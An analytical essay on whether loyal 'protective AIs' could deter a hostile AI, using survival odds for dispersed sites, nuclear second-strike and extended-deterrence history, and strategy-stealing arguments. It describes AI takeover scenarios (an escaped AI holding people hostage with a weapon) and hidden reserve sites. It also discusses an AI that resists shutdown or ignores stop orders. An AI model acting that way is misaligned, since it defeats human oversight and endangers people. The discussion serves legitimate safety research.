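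Governments could try to deter such attacks before protective AIs have to deal with them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a clear American posture on the theft or sabotage of AI systems a significant gap. It proposes committing the government to specific responses, such as economic sanctions. Sanctions might restrain a state, but they would have no exports to target if the aggressor were an AI acting on its own behalf.

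### What dispersal buys

Suppose a protective AI runs at ten sites, and each has a 20 per cent chance of surviving a first strike. If each site's survival is independent of the others, the chance of losing all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. The chance that at least one survives is therefore about 89 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single site.

Now suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance of a common flaw, such as a corrupted update, that lets the aggressor disable every site at once. The chance that anything survives falls to 45 per cent. With n sites, a chance s that each survives and a chance f of a common flaw, it is

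**(1 − f) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)**

| Number of sites | No common flaw | 10% chance of a common flaw | 50% chance of a common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 61% | 34% |
| 10 | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| 20 | 99% | 89% | 49% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 90% | 50% |

In the last column, going from ten sites to fifty raises the chance that at least one survives only from 45 to 50 per cent. Keeping ten sites but halving the chance of a common flaw raises it from 45 to 67 per cent. Using different designs also helps. If five sites run one system and five run another, and each system has an independent 50 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one site survives is 56 per cent. If all ten sites run unrelated systems, it is 65 per cent.

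Distance alone doesn't make sites independent. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres kept apart so that a fire or power cut can't disable them all. All three zones in its Emirates region were within range of the same drones, and Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Iranian attack knocked out two of them.

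Each site's 20 per cent chance of surviving also depends on who is attacking. If the sites share no flaw, the protectors need 11 of them for a 90 per cent chance that at least one survives. They need 45 if a more capable aggressor cuts each site's chance to 5 per cent, and 230 if it cuts it to 1 per cent. A more capable aggressor is also more likely to find a flaw that all the sites share, and adding sites can't compensate for that.

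Adding sites also raises the risk of theft. If each site with a copy of the weights has a 2 per cent chance a year of having them stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 18 per cent for ten sites and 64 per cent for fifty. So an operator who keeps adding sites may eventually make the force easier to defeat.

The most extreme form of dispersal would put a protective AI on ordinary computers all over the world. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which is about stopping rogue systems, predicts that an AI that has spread widely outside data centres would be much harder to shut down. The same would be true of a loyal AI, but its owners couldn't shut it down either if it stopped being loyal. Home computers with slow connections also run large models poorly. Small commercial data centres seem a better compromise. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute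 probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a protective AI could hide among many ordinary facilities.

### What could one surviving site do?

A disk holding an AI's weights in a locked vault would survive almost anything. But the AI couldn't retaliate until someone loaded the weights onto enough chips, supplied power and connected the system to something that can hurt the aggressor.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes dealing with an AI that has escaped control by targeting the data centres, networks, robots, production facilities and power supplies it needs. The plan can succeed even if the AI survives, so long as the AI can't operate freely. An aggressor could use the same plan against a protective AI without having to find every copy.

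Survival calculations should therefore count only sites that can act. With ten independent sites, the chance that at least one survives is 89 per cent. If effective retaliation needs the combined compute of two sites, the chance that enough survive is 62 per cent. If it needs three, the chance is 32 per cent.

The surviving sites must still clear the rest of Wohlstetter's hurdles. Suppose one site is enough, its link to the means of retaliation has a 70 per cent chance of working, and those means have a 60 per cent chance of working after the attack. If these chances are independent, r is 0.89 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 37 per cent, even if the protectors are certain to try. In the first section's example, rC had to be above 20, so C would have to be above about 53. If survival alone guaranteed retaliation, C would have to be above only about 22.4.

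The closest equivalent to a submarine would be a small reserve site with its own power supply, no routine outside connection, and a direct line to one prepared means of retaliation. One per cent of Colossus 2 would be about 15,000 H100-equivalents, drawing some 12 megawatts. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so a site of that size might be enough. The AI there would only have to carry out a plan made in advance, not outwit the aggressor in a long contest. The aggressor would have to know that such sites existed but not where they were, just as Britain's opponents know that it tries to keep a submarine at sea.

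However, a reserve like this would quickly become outdated. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the trend continued, a reserve that started with 1 per cent of the largest site's compute would have 0.3 per cent after one year and less than 0.1 per cent after two. The operators could upgrade it, but each delivery of chips or software might reveal its location or be corrupted. The means of retaliation could stay effective for longer than the model. For example, cutting the power to a building stops any AI running inside it, however capable, until that AI arranges another supply.

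### Do AI races lack a second strike?

The economist David Tan argues that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all human cognitive tasks, has no equivalent of nuclear retaliation. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts with a nuclear stand-off for comparison. A first strike costs I to mount and has a chance π of disarming the enemy. If it succeeds the attacker gains V, and if it fails the attacker suffers retaliation worth D. Waiting is worth zero, so attacking pays only if V is above

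**V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π**

| Chance of disarming the enemy (π) | Smallest prize worth attacking for, with I = 0 and D = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 1 |

This matches the case in the first section in which retaliation follows only a failed attack. The threshold rises as war becomes more destructive but falls quickly as a first strike becomes more reliable.

In the AGI race, π is the chance that the AGI does what its developer wants, and D is a disaster that ruins everyone if it doesn't. The leader pays I to deploy first. If the AGI works, the leader gets most of its value V and the follower gets a share S. Their expected payoffs are

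- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer prefers leading to following if the first of these is larger. The disaster is the same in both, so D cancels out, and the threshold for deploying becomes

**V\* = I / ((1 − 2S)π)**

With I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0, developers deploy once the prize is above 12.5, however bad the disaster would be. But with D = 100, deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. In this region, each developer deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more if the other goes first.

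The cancellation is correct for an accident that harms both sides. Retaliation would harm only the attacker, so that loss wouldn't cancel. If the leader also expected to lose rC to retaliation, the threshold would be (I + rC) / ((1 − 2S)π). With rC = 40 and the other numbers unchanged, it would rise from 12.5 to 62.5. One of Tan's own remedies works in much the same way. Developers would forfeit a large deposit if they deployed an AGI without a safety certificate, so the loss would fall only on the developer that deployed it.

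Tan assumes that there is no second strike rather than deriving it from the model. Tan's reason is that the first AGI would give its owner complete dominance and leave the follower with almost nothing. But a country left with a tiny part of the world economy could still retaliate if it had a submarine at sea, in which case S would be close to zero and r close to one.

The assumption is common in arguments about AI races. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* identifies a similar one in the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed stand-off in which states sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence. That case depends on China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which Delaney treats as a claim that needs examining.

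### Could advanced AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear forces are the best available test of complete dominance, because states designed them to survive a stronger enemy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a superintelligence would defeat them by finding the weapons with better sensors and disabling them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure. They point out that nuclear weapons are old and simple technology, that nobody can hack them directly because they aren't networked, and that physics limits what sensors can detect through churning seawater. They see more danger in the systems that transmit launch orders. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can give the order, so an assassination could delay a response.

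*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also doubts that a disarming attack would succeed. The attacker would have to destroy silos, bombers, mobile launchers and submarines at almost the same moment, and cheap decoys would multiply the targets. Even if it knew roughly where the submarines were, it would need to use many warheads to cover large areas of ocean, which would be very hard for China with only about 600. Command systems also have backups, and according to the essay, attacking them would give the attacker minutes or hours to hunt for the remaining weapons.

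A missile-defence interceptor in orbit can hit a missile only if it is nearby at launch, so the defender needs a large number of them. The essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18. Building such a system would take years, during which the other side could make more warheads or find other ways to deliver them, such as smuggling.

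A first strike combined with defences is more dangerous than either alone. Suppose a first strike destroys 95 per cent of 600 warheads and the other side launches the remaining 30. If defences have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, the attacker has only a 4 per cent chance of avoiding every explosion. Raising the chance of stopping each warhead to 99 per cent gives the attacker a 74 per cent chance. An AI that improved both the strike and the defences could therefore turn a hopeless attack into a tempting one fairly suddenly. The essay considers a combined attack plausible but places little confidence in an attack on the weapons alone.

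Goldstein and Salib expect states threatened with a first strike to give more people the authority to launch, or to build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. A desperate state could also threaten to ruin the climate by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which missile defence couldn't prevent. All of this would make accidental war more likely, so a small force might survive a much stronger opponent only by increasing the danger to everyone.

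An opponent with a large lead might avoid a first strike and instead take small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war to stop, while it got richer and stronger. In Goldstein and Salib's example, American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine because the United States was not itself in mortal danger. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists deniable sabotage and propaganda among such steps, but warns that nobody can reliably predict which step would finally provoke a nuclear response. An aggressor AI could do the same to protectors whose only threat was massive retaliation, gaining a few data centres or concessions each year without ever having to test whether the protectors could survive a first strike.

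### A deterrent that buys time

The essay predicts that if the United States leads in AI, China will keep its nuclear deterrent, because it has its own AI industry to help it resist persuasion, automate its factories and develop new weapons. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that its economy and armed forces will become obsolete until the country is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure. The essay concludes that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a country time, which is of little use without AI of its own.

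The prediction about Russia is less certain than the one about the smaller powers. The Soviet Union collapsed, but no foreign power has conquered Russia since, probably in part because of its nuclear weapons. A deterrent can prevent conquest even if it fails to preserve a country's influence or its government. Humanity might accept a similar bargain with a stronger AI, although safety from attack would be worth less if people gradually lost control of everything outside their own borders.

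The essay's judgement that China could keep its deterrent also implies that a comparable AI base can't mean an equal one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2. That compares only two sites, but it is consistent with China's AI industry having much less hardware than its US rival. If the essay is right, a weaker side needs enough AI to notice new threats and adapt to them in time, which could be well short of parity.

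The capability protectors need depends on how fast both sides work. Suppose an aggressor AI needs two years to work out how to find the protectors' current hiding places, and the protectors need one year to find new ones. The protectors can stay hidden indefinitely, even with a small fraction of the aggressor's compute. If the aggressor's research speeds up until it needs only six months, the protectors are exposed for half of every year, and a patient aggressor would wait until then to strike.

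## Would a protective AI retaliate on humanity's behalf?

A protective AI at a hidden site could outlive everyone it was meant to protect. It could still punish the aggressor, but that wouldn't bring anyone back, and an aggressor that expects the protector to hold back for this reason has little to fear. So r, the chance of retaliation in the deterrence condition, depends on the protector's willingness to retaliate as well as its survival.

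Let w be the chance that protectors who can retaliate choose to do so. In the dispersed-sites example, the protectors had about a 37 per cent chance of being able to hurt the aggressor, so C had to be above about 53 even if they were certain to try. If the aggressor thinks w is only 50 per cent, C must be above 107. If it thinks w is 10 per cent, C must be above 535.

### Trading Boston for Berlin

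Governments face a similar difficulty with extended deterrence, the threat to retaliate for an attack on someone else. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that nobody seemed to doubt American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. West Berlin was the hardest case because it lay deep inside communist East Germany. Preble and Ruiz asked whether the United States would really sacrifice Boston to protect Berlin.

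When President Kennedy visited Paris in 1961, French president Charles de Gaulle told him that the United States would use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory directly threatened, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961). Kennedy replied that losing Europe would mean certain defeat for the United States, so defending Europe was the same as defending the United States. When he asked how France would convince the Germans that it would use its own bomb for them, de Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic.

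As in the earlier brinkmanship example, fighting for Berlin made sense for the United States only if the chance of nuclear war was small, because it would lose far more in such a war than by giving up the city. It could make its promise to defend Berlin more believable by having more at stake there, by limiting the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, or by finding ways to fight that were less likely to lead to one.

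The Western garrison in Berlin couldn't have stopped the Soviet army, but as Schelling put it, "they can die", and he thought no president could leave their deaths unanswered. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), doubt that tripwires work. They note that the United States eventually withdrew after attackers killed its peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. An attacker can also hope to seize the territory before reinforcements arrive and then dare the defender to retake it. In their view, a substantial American force deterred North Korea from invading the South in 1949, and the small one that remained in 1950 failed to. But much else changed in between, including the communist victory in China, so the comparison can't settle whether tripwires work. Berlin is also weak evidence that they do, since the archives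 suggest that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade the city.

Slack argues in a University of Chicago dissertation that tripwires deter conventional war, but that determined attackers turn to lesser moves that don't trigger them.

American planners also tried to give presidents options between surrender and all-out war. *Alliance Relations and Berlin* (2021), from the German-American studies institute AICGS, traces the strategy of flexible response to the autumn of 1961. The plans included small steps of escalation and non-nuclear battles involving several divisions. In the 1970s the Nixon administration applied the idea to nuclear weapons, planning limited strikes that would spare many valuable targets so that the enemy still had something to lose. Schlesinger, then defence secretary, wanted "measured responses to aggression which bear some relation to the provocation".

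European allies liked flexible response even less than the threat of massive retaliation, because it could mean a long war in Germany. De Gaulle similarly objected to small nuclear weapons, which he thought might devastate central Europe while America and Russia stayed unharmed. A strategy that makes a protector's promise easier to keep can therefore make war worse for the people being protected. If two AIs fought a limited war by sabotaging each other's power supplies, people would lose electricity too.

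### Does protecting others take more capability?

Herman Kahn wanted to deter "extreme provocations" with the threat of an American first strike. As *Notes on Herman Kahn* explains, anything that makes Soviet retaliation look less reliable makes such a strike look more likely. The threat is believable only if American forces can limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. Kroenig makes the same argument for superiority when a country has allies to defend.

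Limited strikes also use up weapons. The United States had 7,940 deployed nuclear weapons in 1974 and could set some aside for small strikes without much weakening its main war plan. *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*, an essay about deterring China, points out that this is harder with today's much smaller arsenal.

Allies' fears also matter. Trachtenberg (2012), in *US Extended Deterrence*, argues that reassuring an ally may take more than deterring its enemy, and that an ally who feels unsafe may build its own bomb. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) also treats protecting allies as a separate demand on American forces. Gasser (2025), in *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, worries that a war with both Russia and China could force the United States to abandon one region or rely more on nuclear weapons, and she wants allies to take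 over some of the work.

The statistical evidence for larger arsenals is mixed. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, 1984) studied 54 attempts to protect another state between 1900 and 1980. Success was associated with close economic and political ties and a favourable local military balance, but not systematically with the overall strategic balance. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) used a different statistical model and found that nuclear weapons and formal alliances mattered. Researchers writing for LSE (2014) agreed that an alliance with a nuclear power helps a great deal, but found it more effective than stationing nuclear forces abroad. The Carnegie Endowment's *Extended Deterrence and Communicating Resolve* (2009) similarly complains that Americans have always tended to focus on the weapons.

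These studies have the same selection effects as the research on nuclear crises. Still, both Huth and Russett's data and the Korean comparison suggest that the local military balance matters for deterrence. A protector may need to be strong near what it guards, but not stronger everywhere.

### When the people are dead or captive

A loyal AI's promise to retaliate is more credible than an American president's in one respect. De Gaulle doubted Kennedy's promise to defend Europe because the United States had its own cities to lose. A protective AI needn't value its own survival except as a means of protecting people, so threatening its data centres alone won't deter it.

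But the president had reasons to fight that the AI might lack. American troops might have retaken Berlin, and Schelling thought the United States had to defend the city largely so that the Soviet Union would believe other American promises. If an aggressor has killed everyone, there is nobody left to rescue and no other promise to keep. A protector that cares only about people would have no reason to retaliate. It might even agree not to retaliate in exchange for something it still valued, such as the safety of stored human embryos.

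Survivors of an attack give the protector a reason to act, but the aggressor can also hold them hostage. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, 2025) sketches a takeover in which an AI escapes from training and persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. The AI fires the weapon once and threatens to fire again unless people obey. Suppose retaliating against this AI had a 10 per cent chance of freeing 4 billion captives and a 30 per cent chance of getting them killed. A protector that cared about them would probably not retaliate.

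Governments sometimes refuse to pay ransoms because paying encourages more kidnapping, but that reason is much weaker once one kidnapper holds everybody. An aggressor that understood this would rather capture humanity than exterminate it, and the more the protective AI cared about the captives, the easier it would be to blackmail.

### An AI that retaliates regardless

Schelling's remedy is to give up the choice in advance. A general who burns the bridge behind his army has to fight, so the enemy can't count on him to retreat. Schelling thought it could even make sense to bind oneself to a threat as disastrous as nuclear war, provided the other side understood the arrangement and could control its own actions. He mentions a 1949 Norwegian directive that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order. They were to assume that any order to stop was false, and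 to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb the country in return.

An AI could follow an order to retaliate more reliably than people would. Developers could train it to treat carrying out the threat as a goal in itself, or connect its means of retaliation to a simple dead-hand switch. But if a protective AI treats every order to stop as enemy deception, its owners can't switch it off even if it turns out to be disloyal.

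The Soviet Union came close to building an automatic retaliation system. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was designed to transmit a launch order after an American strike had killed the leadership. By most accounts, someone had to activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a bunker gained the authority to launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can hardly have added much to deterrence. It may have done more to calm Soviet leaders, who had less reason to launch at the first warning if they trusted that someone would retaliate after their deaths.

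Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, deciding in advance how to respond if an attack destroys the government. The commander opens it only if that happens. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding back, leaving it to the commander's judgement, and putting the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so an enemy has to guess at w. A guess of 50 per cent is probably enough to deter an enemy when C is the destruction of Moscow. Protective AIs might only be able to do much less damage to another AI, so doubts about their willingness to retaliate would matter more. Sealed instructions could still be useful for protective AIs, because people could approve retaliation while they were alive and free to refuse.

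The aggressor would also have to believe in the commitment. People could let it inspect the protector's weights, but then it could rehearse attacks on a copy. Even full access might not convince it, because a system that retaliates in every simulation might behave differently once the humans were really dead. A simple switch would be easier to inspect. The protectors could build ten, let the aggressor examine any two, and hide the other eight. If it found that both would work, it would have some evidence that the rest would too, though it couldn't be sure that nobody altered them later.

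### False alarms

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the warning was false. An automatic system would need to be at least as good as Petrov at recognising mistakes.

Suppose that a real attack comes once in a thousand years, and the alarm detects 99 per cent of real attacks but also goes off by mistake once a century. Only about 9 per cent of alarms would then be real. A system that retaliated at every alarm would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of attacking without cause within 50 years. A third AI could also fake an attack to trick the protectors into destroying a rival that had kept its agreement.

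False alarms also weaken deterrence. Defense Priorities quotes Schelling's remark that a threat to shoot someone if he takes one more step works only if it includes a promise not to shoot if he stops. In an earlier example, ten years of peace at 3 a year gave a Q of 30. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that mistaken retaliation takes away all gains from then on, Q falls to about 23. The expected loss from retaliation must then be about 27, rather than 20, to deter an attack.

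### Retaliation that people have to live through

Nuclear strikes on an aggressor AI's data centres could spread fallout, and enough of them might darken the sky and ruin crops. That would hurt surviving people far more than an AI with copies elsewhere, because an AI, unlike either side in the Cold War, doesn't need clean air or harvests. Cutting off its electricity is less destructive, but hospitals and water pumps may depend on the same grid, and the aggressor could deliberately put its hardware next to them.

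A loyal AI has a strong reason not to carry out a threat of mass destruction while many people are alive, because doing so could kill them. If everyone is already dead, it no longer has any reason to retaliate. Protectors might therefore deter an aggressor better if they could cut the power to one building than if they could devastate a continent, since the aggressor would be more likely to believe they would carry out the smaller threat.

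### Fighting within the law

Barten and Martin think the law would hold back a protective AI even if it were willing and able to act. A loyal AI acts for people or organisations that must obey the law, while an aggressor can break into servers, pay helpers with stolen money and manipulate people. They consider five legal forms a defensive AI might take.

| Legal form | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Security company | Few powers outside its clients' own servers |
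| Police | Can act only after someone breaks the law, and only on its own state's territory |
| Army | Can't normally act against its own citizens, and may start a war by acting abroad |
| Security service | Can sometimes operate outside local law, but discovery may lead to escalation |
| Sovereign | Limited by the constitution, and may need a democratic mandate of its own |

A police AI could do nothing about a takeover that relied only on lawful persuasion. The owner of a dangerous AI could also be an obstacle, because they might not believe it was dangerous or might want it to take over. Barten and Martin add that if an aggressor can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, defences in other domains won't prevent it. They call this a theorem, though it is true almost by definition.

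They also recognise that a lawful protector may have money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. These advantages could matter a great deal while the authorities still function. For example, a protector can ask a power company to disconnect a building, whereas an aggressor has to hack or deceive the company. Governments could also give defensive AIs wider powers, although Barten and Martin warn that these powers could be dangerous too. The law is probably a smaller obstacle to retaliation after an open attack than to early action against an AI that hasn't yet done anything illegal.

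Getting human approval in time may be the harder constraint after an open attack. If the attack takes an hour and the people in charge need a day to decide, the protector must either act without them or act too late. Those people could approve small, reversible responses in advance, such as disconnecting a data centre for a day, and keep larger decisions for themselves, so that the protector's mistakes would do much less harm.

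The replies on the forum LessWrong mostly did not address the legal argument. Ben Pace objected that much of the post read as if a language model had written it. Barten said that AI had helped with about half of the text, and that he and Martin vouched for all of it. Seth Herd found the post long and vague, but thought it contributed to a neglected subject. He saw existing nuclear weapons as the biggest risk. He also expected the proposed defences to work against human-level AI but not against AI with truly superhuman strategy, so they would gain only months or years. He thought that probably only nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover could last. Barten replied that people disagree about how powerful AI will become, so planners should prepare both for a world where attackers win and for one where defenders do.

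Herd's objection is mainly about capability. If he is right, letting protective AIs ignore the law wouldn't save them from a much stronger aggressor.

### Threats worth carrying out

A threat is easier to believe if the protector would still have a good reason to carry it out after the attack. Suppose an aggressor considers seizing a data centre, and the protectors are certain to be able to respond. One response would cost the aggressor 100 but harm so many people that the aggressor puts w, the chance that the protectors would be willing to carry it out, at 10 per cent. Another would cost only 25, but the aggressor puts w at 90 per cent. The expected cost, rC, is 10 for the first response and 22.5 for the second. If rC has to be above 20, as in the first section's example, only the smaller threat deters the attack.

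Proportionate threats like this suit limited breaches, where humanity survives and has future agreements to protect. They work less well against an attempt to seize everything, because if it succeeds there may be no future agreements to enforce. To counter such an attempt, the protectors need responses that take away what the aggressor has gained. *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* recommends limited strikes that defend whatever the two sides are fighting over, such as hitting an invasion fleet on its way to Taiwan. A protective AI could similarly shut down a data centre the aggressor had just captured, or free the aggressor's captives. A loyal AI would want to do these things even if nobody had threatened to do them.

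However, taking back a data centre requires more capability than punishing its new owner. A weak protector might manage to cut the power once, but to recapture the site it would have to beat the aggressor there, perhaps repeatedly. If Huth and Russett are right about the local balance, protectors might not need superiority everywhere, but they would have to choose which places to defend most strongly, and the aggressor could then attack elsewhere.

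## Would holding most of the world's compute be enough?

Protective AIs have to win a fight to keep a data centre or take one back. If they held most of the world's compute, they might win nearly all such fights, which would push p, the chance that an attack succeeds, close to zero. Whether they would win that often depends on how reliably having more compute leads to victory, and on whether the smaller side has options that the larger side lacks.

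### Copying a smaller rival

The best-known argument for the safety of a majority, the strategy-stealing argument, takes its name from board games. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and one of them must win. In the 1940s the mathematician John Nash proved that the second player can't have a winning strategy, though his proof doesn't reveal any winning moves. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

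*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) uses a looser version of the idea. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AIs control the other 99 per cent. The humans could split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. For example, if the AI has a good way of making money, an aligned AI can use the same method to make money for the humans. No group has an advantage over the others, so the humans should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future. Christiano specifies that this influence must be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it.

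A majority can copy a minority's strategy, but not the other way around. If an AI gains influence by cooperating mainly with others who share its values, a majority can do the same and will find plenty of partners, while a minority that copied a majority would find few. Christiano adds that a majority doesn't have to copy a harmful strategy, because it can often stop the minority from using it.

He took the argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's games, each player chooses an action and the players divide a fixed total of 1, under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If it knows the opposing coalition's strategy, it can secure an average of at least (k − 1)/k of the total by forming k − 1 groups of the same size as the opposing coalition, each independently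 following that strategy. By symmetry, the opposing coalition does no better on average than any of these groups, so it gets an average of at most 1/k.

| Majority's share of the players | Share of the total it can secure |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A minority has no such guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which only the players who choose the most popular action receive anything. A coalition of more than half the players can agree on a random action and take nearly everything.

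A small majority is guaranteed less than its size suggests. Suppose five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more common colour pay 1 each, and the others split the money evenly. Two players form a team and choose different colours. The other three lose 3 in total if they all choose the same colour, and 0.5 if they split two and one, so they lose even if they know what the team of two has chosen.

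Taylor points out that applying the theorem requires the majority to know the minority's strategy, but a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Taylor also notes that good moves depend on where a player is, so copying an opponent takes more than repeating its actions. A more important limitation for defence is that the theorem assumes the players always divide the same total, so none of them can gain by destroying something.

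### What a majority cannot copy

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from. He lists eleven ways it could fail.

| Possible failure | How it could help the other side |
|---|---|
| Alignment | People can build powerful AIs but can't make them loyal |
| Changing values | People's values shift from one generation to the next |
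| Institutions | The most effective organisations may pursue something other than what people want |
| Human fragility | An AI can threaten people's lives or the ecosystems they need |
| Persuasion as a weakness | Changing what people want redirects the AIs that serve them |
| Uneven persuasion | Some values are easier to promote than others |
| Bargaining | A minority can threaten to destroy what the majority values |
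| Recklessness | Some agents accept risks that cautious ones refuse |
| Coordination | AIs with precise goals may find it easier to work together |
| Simulations | Influence over simulated worlds may follow unfamiliar rules |
| Other preferences | People spend resources on things other than future influence |

He regards alignment as the most important. Protective AIs are loyal by definition, so that problem is solved here, but most of the other problems remain. The last one alone can greatly shrink a majority. If people with 99 per cent of the world's resources devote only a tenth of them to gaining influence, while the AI devotes all of its 1 per cent, the effective ratio is 9.9 to 1 and the AI's share of the influence is about 9 per cent.

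A destructive attack is a harder problem because the side that strikes first can destroy the other before it responds, even if both began with equal capabilities. The protectors could in principle strike first, but they would have to know that the aggressor existed and be willing to start the war. An aggressor that controls 1 per cent of the world's resources has a strong reason to stay hidden until it is ready. Some critics of Christiano's argument think that, with present technology, a hostile group with a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's resources would have a good chance of wiping out everyone else.

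Barten and Martin find that the balance between attack and defence varies by domain and is uncertain overall. They recommend several imperfect layers of defence, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese. Three independent layers that each stop 80 per cent of attacks would together let through 0.8 per cent. But an aggressor that could make 100 separate attempts would still have a 55 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Layers work far better if a failed attempt leaves the aggressor much worse off or reveals where it is.

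Threats against people are also hard to copy. In Christiano's example, agents with one set of values hold 99 per cent of the world and agents with another hold 1 per cent. The minority threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't usefully make the same threat, because it has far more to lose. Conceding would lose the majority 49 of its 99 percentage points, while refusing would lose all 99 if the minority is serious. Conceding therefore has the lower expected loss if the majority thinks the chance that the threat is genuine is above 49.5 per cent. More compute could help the protectors stop the minority from getting a weapon that makes such a threat possible, but it would help them much less once the minority had one.

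Christiano notes that an AI can be fragile too, since it depends on complicated infrastructure that people may need less. He considers an extreme remedy for human fragility, storing people until it is safe to revive them. He thinks this would work but is almost certain it won't be necessary. Isolation could protect people from manipulation, but many wouldn't want to give up talking to one another.

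Some human values may be harder to serve. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's post. A corrigible AI accepts correction from the people it serves and lets them shut it down. But people make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that works out what they would want if they understood everything. People may also not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it, and then their AI can't copy it.

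Christiano replied that people don't need to direct each step. They could ask an AI to make money and ensure they stay in control of it, or to gain influence they can use later. He also takes "in control" to mean what people would accept as control after reflection. Wei Dai answered that an AI might then resist a real attempt to switch it off, if it believed its owner would, on reflection, want it to keep running.

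Christiano's reply works reasonably well for making money, because an owner can check the balance afterwards. It is less convincing for defence, because an aggressor can deceive the people who can switch a protector off. An aggressor AI with no owners doesn't have this weakness.

Carlsmith took the worry about values further in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?* He expects advanced AI to make human labour uncompetitive, but this needn't make human values uncompetitive. Parents, for example, can hire a guard much stronger than they are to protect their children. He worries that the values themselves could be a handicap even if the guard is perfectly loyal. For instance, protectors might refuse to lie or have to keep frail human bodies alive.

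Carlsmith's most extreme example is an AI with "locust-like" values, which wants to consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would regret that waste, and might agree to a slower race with its rivals. Because the locust-like AI values the consumption itself, no agreement can make both sides better off. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some way of restraining such systems, although he finds the necessary controls frightening.

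A reader of the talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that defenders would have the advantage in space, so that locusts couldn't take much from anyone who had already settled there. But they worried that an agent with very few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would destroy everything it reached. If that is possible, protectors would have to police every place where someone might do it, and a large majority elsewhere would not help.

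### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality trade off in simple battles. His linear law describes soldiers who fight one against one, as in a narrow pass. A side's strength is its numbers multiplied by the effectiveness of each fighter, so 30 fighters can match 70 if each of the 30 is about 2.3 times as effective.

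His square law applies when everyone can fire at anyone. Suppose side A has A fighters who each remove a opponents per minute, and side B has B fighters who each remove b. A then loses bB fighters a minute and B loses aA. Throughout the battle, the quantity

**aA² − bB²**

stays constant, and the side whose term is larger wins. Numbers count twice because a larger force deals more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

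| Ratio of forces | Effectiveness the smaller side needs, linear law | The same, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 2.3 times | 5.4 times |
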